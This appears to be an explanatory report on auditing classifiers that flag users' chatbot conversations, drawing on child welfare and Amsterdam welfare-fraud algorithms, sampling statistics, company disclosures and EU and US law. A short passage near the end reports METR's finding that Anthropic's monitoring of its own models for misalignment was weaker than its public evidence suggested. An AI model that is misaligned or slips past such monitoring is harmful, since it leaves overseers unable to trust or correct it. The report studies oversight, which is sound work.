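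Suppose a classifier flags 0.1% of harmless conversations in one dialect and 0.2% in another. If reviewers wrongly escalate 1% of those flags in both dialects, a harmless conversation is very unlikely to be escalated, but the risk is still twice as high in the second dialect. If they escalate 1% in the first dialect and 3% in the second, the risk is six times as high in the second. Review then removes at least 97% of the false flags in each dialect but triples the relative disparity.

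Reviewers can do even less about cases the classifier misses. In the test, the larger Qwen3Guard model caught 91% of the implicit hate in English and 37% in Arabic. If a company used such a classifier and its reviewers recognized 80% of the real cases they saw, together they would catch 73% in English and 29% in Arabic. Even perfect reviewers could raise the Arabic figure only to 37%.

### Measuring a gap without knowing who users are

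Allegheny County records each child's race, and all the findings on race there depend on those records. A chatbot company usually knows a conversation's language and perhaps the user's country. If it doesn't record race or disability, it can't directly compare false flags between those groups.

Detecting a difference between false positive rates of 0.1% and 0.2% with 80% power takes about 23,500 harmless conversations from each group, by a standard calculation. A large company could collect that many in minutes if it knew which conversations belonged to which group. When it compares many groups, it must also allow for differences that arise by chance. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if ten languages all have a true error rate of 10%, and the company tests 100 cases in each, the best and worst measured rates will differ by about 9 percentage points on average.

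The company could use software to guess which users write in a particular dialect, but wrong guesses would hide part of the gap in false positive rates. Suppose the true rate is 0.2% for speakers of the dialect and 0.1% for everyone else. If 70% of the users labeled as speakers actually speak the dialect, and 10% of the remaining users do too, the measured rates will be 0.17% and 0.11%. The speakers' true rate is twice as high as everyone else's, but it would appear to be only about one and a half times as high. Many Black users also don't write in African American English, and some people who do are not Black, so the company could not measure a racial gap this way even with a perfect dialect detector.

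With paired tests, a company can avoid guessing about real users. Native speakers write the same harmless message in two dialects, and the company checks whether its classifier flags one dialect more often. It can give the same pairs to reviewers to see whether they correct the difference. But these tests cover only the messages someone thought to write, and they don't measure how often real users send similar ones.

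A company could instead ask a sample of users to volunteer their race or disability for an audit. Those who agree may differ from those who refuse, and people who fear surveillance have good reason to refuse. Asking about disability is especially difficult because it would create the kind of record that worried the Allegheny auditors. The company should keep any answers it collects away from the classifier and from anyone who reviews those users' conversations.

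## How can anyone tell whether the system works?

To find out whether a flagging system works, someone has to check its decisions, including its decisions to do nothing, against independent information. Allegheny County kept and shared enough records for outsiders to do much of this. AI companies have described their review process and published some totals, but they haven't published how often they get cases wrong.

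### What Allegheny County opened to outsiders

In December 2015, eight months before screeners began using the AFST, the county asked for bids to evaluate it. The county therefore committed to outside evaluation before anyone knew whether the results would be favorable. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, a Stanford University team studied the tool's effects, and the research firm Hornby Zeller Associates surveyed and interviewed staff. Two academics also reviewed the tool's ethics before launch. The county published all of this work, along with the developers' methods and a full list of the variables in version 2.

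The county also gave data to its critics. The ACLU says it received anonymized records from 2010 to 2014 with about 800 variables, the weights for several versions of the model, and three months of data from live use in 2021. Its auditors twice asked the county in early 2023 to comment on their critical findings, and had received no reply when they published. The county has answered some other critics on its web page.

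This openness did not prevent mistakes. The county at first overstated the model's AUC because of how the developers had split the data between building and testing the model. The corrected figure was 0.70. Later, the definitions of some mental health diagnoses changed, so certain variables became much more or less common than in the training data. Analysts had to spot this by hand, and the county then started building software to raise an alert when a variable's values shift.

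Screeners may have noticed early that some scores were wrong. In surveys that ended in February 2017, nearly three quarters of screeners said they occasionally saw a score that seemed inaccurate, and another 11% said they often did. The glitch that gave some families the wrong scores lasted two more years. Many of these complaints were probably ordinary disagreements with the model, but this was hard to check because the software saved too few of its intermediate calculations for anyone to trace a score back to the records quickly. The county has since given screeners a way to report scores that surprise them.

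The evaluation of the tool's effects also came late. Stanford's team finished it in March 2019, four months after the county had replaced the version the team studied. The county had decided against a randomized trial, mainly for practical reasons.

People judging a tool need to see the studies as well as the agency's summary of them. Allegheny County DHS's *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* says the tool cut the racial gap in investigations of the highest-risk reports by 83%. In the 2024 version of Rittenhouse and colleagues' study, the reduction works out to about 65%. The summary may rely on an earlier draft or a slightly different measure, but people can discover such differences only when the research is public.

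### Why other places dropped their tools

Illinois ended its program, Rapid Safety Feedback, in 2017. The head of the state's child welfare agency said it "didn't seem to be predicting much" (Associated Press, 2017). The $366,000 program had failed to flag several high-risk children, some of whom died. In two of those cases, the *Chicago Tribune* found many data entry errors. The software also often failed to link siblings' cases.

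The program gave 369 children a "100 percent" chance of death or serious injury within two years, and 4,100 a "90 percent" chance, according to Gizmodo. Taken literally, the second figure meant that about 3,700 of those 4,100 would die or be seriously injured. Anyone could have tested that claim by counting the deaths and injuries. Eckerd Connects, the nonprofit that created the program, replied that the scores showed how closely a case resembled past tragedies. It regretted its wording but stood by the model, and blamed errors in the state's data.

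Los Angeles County gave a more useful account of why it abandoned an earlier tool, Project AURA. *Examination of Using Structured Decision Making and Predictive Analytics* (Nash, 2017), a report to the county's supervisors, describes a test that correctly identified 171 children at the highest risk but also produced 3,829 false positives, a precision of about 4%. Nash, a retired judge who led the county's Office of Child Protection, feared that so many false alarms would overwhelm the agency. The vendor also kept the model's workings secret, so the county could not see what drove the scores.

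Oregon said much less about why it stopped using its screening tool in June 2022, after four years. It told staff that the change would reduce disparities in who was investigated, although the developers had already built in a "fairness correction". *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases* (Ho and Burke, 2022) reports that the agency cited "extensive analysis" but declined to give details. Other agencies therefore cannot tell whether the correction failed or whether the tool just didn't fit Oregon's new screening process, which was the other reason the state gave.

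In California, people disagreed about the tool itself. The Centre for Social Data Analytics' *California Child Welfare Predictive Risk Model Proof of Concept* says the model was better than the state's existing checklist at identifying children who would have long or intensive contact with child protection. The state still abandoned the model, and NCCPR's *In child welfare, where do ethics reviews come from?* (2022) says officials concluded that it overlooked real safety threats and could worsen racial bias. Both accounts could be right, since a model can be more accurate than a checklist and still miss too many children.

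The state also rejected parts of the project's ethics review. The reviewers had accepted using race as a predictor, but the state said in a 2019 memo that this would add another source of bias. NCCPR objects that the lead reviewer had coauthored work with one of the model's developers, and that one of Allegheny's ethics reviewers had similar ties. NCCPR campaigns against these tools, but its complaint is reasonable because an agency should not rely on a developer's coauthor for an independent review.

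Interest in risk scoring has continued despite these withdrawals. Los Angeles County began testing a different model in three offices in August 2021, according to *The Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Pilot* (DCFS, 2022). The federal government now promotes such models too, and its Administration for Children and Families (ACF) has awarded $6 million to ten jurisdictions to try them.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

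Amsterdam tested its tool, Smart Check, more thoroughly than most of these agencies tested theirs. Smart Check scored welfare applications to decide which ones to investigate. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations and left out gender, nationality and age. The city hoped to investigate fewer people while finding a larger share of incorrect applications.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how the city tested its model. The city first ran the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, and staff reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city then compared groups by their "false positive share", the share of all applicants in a group who were wrongly flagged. Applicants without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens.

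The city also measured its caseworkers' mistakes, which agencies rarely do before introducing a tool. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that caseworkers had the opposite bias. The developers then changed the training data to give less weight to non-Western applicants whose applications contained serious errors and more to Western ones. In tests, this removed most of the gap by nationality.

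In mid-2023, the city tried the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 new applications. The bias came back in the other direction:

| Who made the decision | Wrong flags by nationality | Wrong flags by gender |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | More for Dutch applicants | More for women |
| First model, in tests | More for non-Dutch applicants | More for men |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | More for Dutch applicants | More for women |

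Smart Check also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. A likely reason for the extra flags is that more than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A higher threshold could have reduced the flags, but the reversed bias is harder to explain.

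Some of the gap between women and men could have been chance. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men. Women were 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged, so the model would have wrongly flagged about 98 of them. Chance could easily produce a difference of 18 in groups of that size. If the model had wrongly flagged several times as many people with the same 22% gap, chance would be a much less likely explanation.

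The project's manager wanted another year to test and refine the model, but admitted that the city could not "definitely" say it wasn't discriminating. In November 2023, the city official in charge of social affairs stopped the pilot and later said that such bias would have been very hard to justify. The city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants. It went back to using caseworkers, whose bias it had measured but not corrected.

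The pilot was worth running because the earlier test results were wrong. The City of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, an entry in a public algorithm register, said that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process and judged applications better than staff did. An AI company that tests a classifier on last year's conversations could also get wrong results.

Amsterdam also let outsiders design tests to run on its data. European privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so journalists wrote the tests, city staff ran them on the real data, and the journalists received only the totals. The journalists had to trust the city to run the tests honestly, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. Still, an AI company could let outside researchers test its flagging the same way, without showing them anyone's conversations.

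### Five audits for a system that flags conversations

**Blind second review** checks whether reviewers are consistent. A second person judges the same conversation without knowing the first verdict. Because reviewers dismiss most cases, overall agreement can be high even when they often disagree about which ones to escalate. Suppose two reviewers read the same 1,000 conversations and each escalates 20, but only five are the same. They agree on 970 conversations, or 97%, but on only five of the 35 that at least one of them escalated. A company should report both figures. Agreement doesn't show that a verdict is correct, since both reviewers can be wrong.

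**Planted test cases** are realistic conversations, some dangerous and some harmless, that staff or outside experts write and slip into the system. Because the right answers are known, the company can tell whether the classifier missed a dangerous case or a reviewer dismissed it. The company needs a safeguard to keep anyone from calling the police about a planted case. If reviewers catch 45 of 50 dangerous cases, their true catch rate for similar cases is probably between 78% and 97%. Real threats may be harder to recognize than invented ones.

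**Logs of overrides** let people reconstruct a decision later. For each case, the log should record the score, the model version, what the reviewer could see, the verdict and the reason. Poor records made this hard in Los Angeles County. Nash describes a review there of 726 cases in which a child had died or suffered another critical incident. Only 17% of the reports mentioned the risk checklist, so for the rest, no one could tell from the reports alone whether staff had misused it or overruled a correct warning.

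**Appeal outcomes** can reveal mistaken bans, but most people may never appeal. Suppose a company bans 1,000 users, 50 appeal and 20 win. The company overturned 40% of the appealed bans but only 2% of all bans. If the appeals were decided correctly, the share of mistaken bans could be anywhere from 2% to 97%, because nobody checked the other 950. The company could narrow this range by putting a random sample of those 950 through the same appeal process.

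**Reading unflagged conversations** is the only one of the five methods that looks for real threats the system missed in ordinary traffic, but it is also the most expensive.

### How many unflagged conversations would someone have to read?

Suppose staff read n randomly chosen unflagged conversations and find no real threats. If a fraction p of all unflagged conversations contain real threats, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. For small p, that value is very close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the "rule of three".

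| Conversations read, with no threats found | 95% upper bound | Missed threats this allows in a billion conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 30,000,000 | 1 in 10 million | 100 |

Showing that the rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million readings. At a minute each, that is 50,000 hours, or a year's work for about 25 people. If readers recognize only 80% of the threats they see, the number of readings rises to 3.75 million.

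Even reading three million conversations might prove very little. In the earlier invented example, only one conversation in a million contained a real plan of violence. A classifier that caught none of these plans would miss one per million conversations, so a bound of one in a million could not distinguish it from a good classifier. The classifier in the example caught 90% of the plans and missed about one per ten million unflagged conversations, so a sample of 30 million unflagged conversations would contain about three missed plans.

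A company can find more missed plans by reading more of the conversations that scored just below the threshold. Suppose 10 million of the 999 million unflagged conversations scored in that range, and they contain 90 of the 100 missed plans. Staff who read a random 300,000 of those 10 million would expect to find 2.7 missed plans, compared with 0.3 if they read a random three million of all the unflagged conversations.

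To estimate the total, the company has to correct for having read more in one band than another. If band h contains N_h conversations, and staff read n_h of them and find m_h missed threats, the estimate is:

total missed threats = sum over all bands of (N_h / n_h) × m_h

The company needs some readings from every band for this to work. To get a low upper bound with fewer readings, it must also assume something about the low-scoring conversations. Suppose it is confident that threats are at most a hundredth as common there as in the upper band. If r is the rate in the upper band, the total is at most 10 million × r plus 989 million × r/100, or about 20 million × r. For the overall rate to be below one in a million, r must be below about one in 20,000. By the rule of three, finding no threats in 60,000 readings from the upper band would show this, compared with three million readings if the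 company sampled from all conversations.

Without that assumption, the saving disappears. If staff also read 60,000 low-scoring conversations and found no threats, the other 989 million could still contain about 49,000 missed threats. The assumption is least safe where the classifier is weakest, as the classifier was for Hindi in Sabadin and colleagues' tests. A company should therefore sample each language separately and read more low-scoring conversations in languages its classifier handles badly.

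All of this reading intrudes on people's privacy. Nearly every conversation in the sample would be harmless, and some would be about illness, sex or a failing marriage. Concentrating the sample near the threshold reduces the number of conversations read, but a larger share of them would come from people whose harmless writing resembles a threat. A company could remove names, limit who reads the sample and delete the copies afterward. It should also decide in advance what readers should do if they find a real threat, since few people would accept a reader ignoring one for the sake of the audit.

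A company could have a language model read the sample first and pass only doubtful conversations to people. Fewer strangers would then read private chats, but the audit would miss any threat the model missed. Letting users opt out would protect those who object, although someone planning an attack might be especially likely to opt out.

### What AI companies disclose

OpenAI has not published audit results like these for its safety review. It gives no error rates for its reviewers and does not say how many appeals succeed. It reports the total number of police referrals, but like the number of investigations a child welfare agency opens, that total does not show how the cases turned out. OpenAI offers two news reports as evidence that the referrals work, but they do not cover the other cases.

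OpenAI's first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, will cover the second half of 2026, and the company plans to publish one every six months. It has promised to include anonymized examples, policy changes and "relevant data", but it will decide which findings are "meaningful". Rijo points out that OpenAI has not committed to specific metrics, such as police referrals by country, the number of banned accounts or the error rates of its age prediction system.

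The most useful additions would be the number of flags, the share reviewers dismissed, and the share of police referrals that police judged credible. OpenAI could also publish how many planted cases its staff caught and how many unflagged conversations they read. None of these figures would identify a user. The company could reasonably keep its exact thresholds secret, since people planning violence might use them to avoid detection.

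Anthropic has let outsiders examine a different kind of monitoring, which looks for dangerous behavior by its own models. In October 2026, the evaluation group METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, as Anthropic had said, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

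METR also saw examples that the public version leaves out, which led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a good reason to give auditors confidential access, because a company's published evidence can make its monitoring look better than it is. We can't infer from METR's assessment how well Anthropic's reviewers judge threats from users.

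### What the law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. So how much reviewers defer to a score can matter legally, and a company might not escape the rule by having someone approve whatever the software recommends.

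The EU's Digital Services Act goes further on reporting and appeals. It requires hosting services to tell the authorities promptly if they learn of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. Online platforms must let users challenge a ban, and cannot leave the decision to software alone. Yearly transparency reports must include indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated moderation. These rules have applied in full since February 2024. The drafters had in mind services that store or spread users' posts, so it is unclear how far the rules cover private conversations with a chatbot.

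The EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a "high-risk" system be able to override it and stay aware of automation bias. The high-risk list includes tools that public authorities use to decide who gets welfare benefits, but it does not clearly cover a company's scanning of its own users' chats. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

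American rules are more scattered. According to Lighthouse Reports, New York City has required bias audits of AI hiring tools since July 2023. Ho and Burke describe a 2022 Senate bill that would have created national oversight of automated systems, but Congress did not pass it. Chatbot companies still have no clear duty to report planned violence.

California has a narrower law on self-harm. Since January 2026, companies that run companion chatbots there have needed a procedure for responding when users express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, they must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, but not how many at-risk users their software missed.
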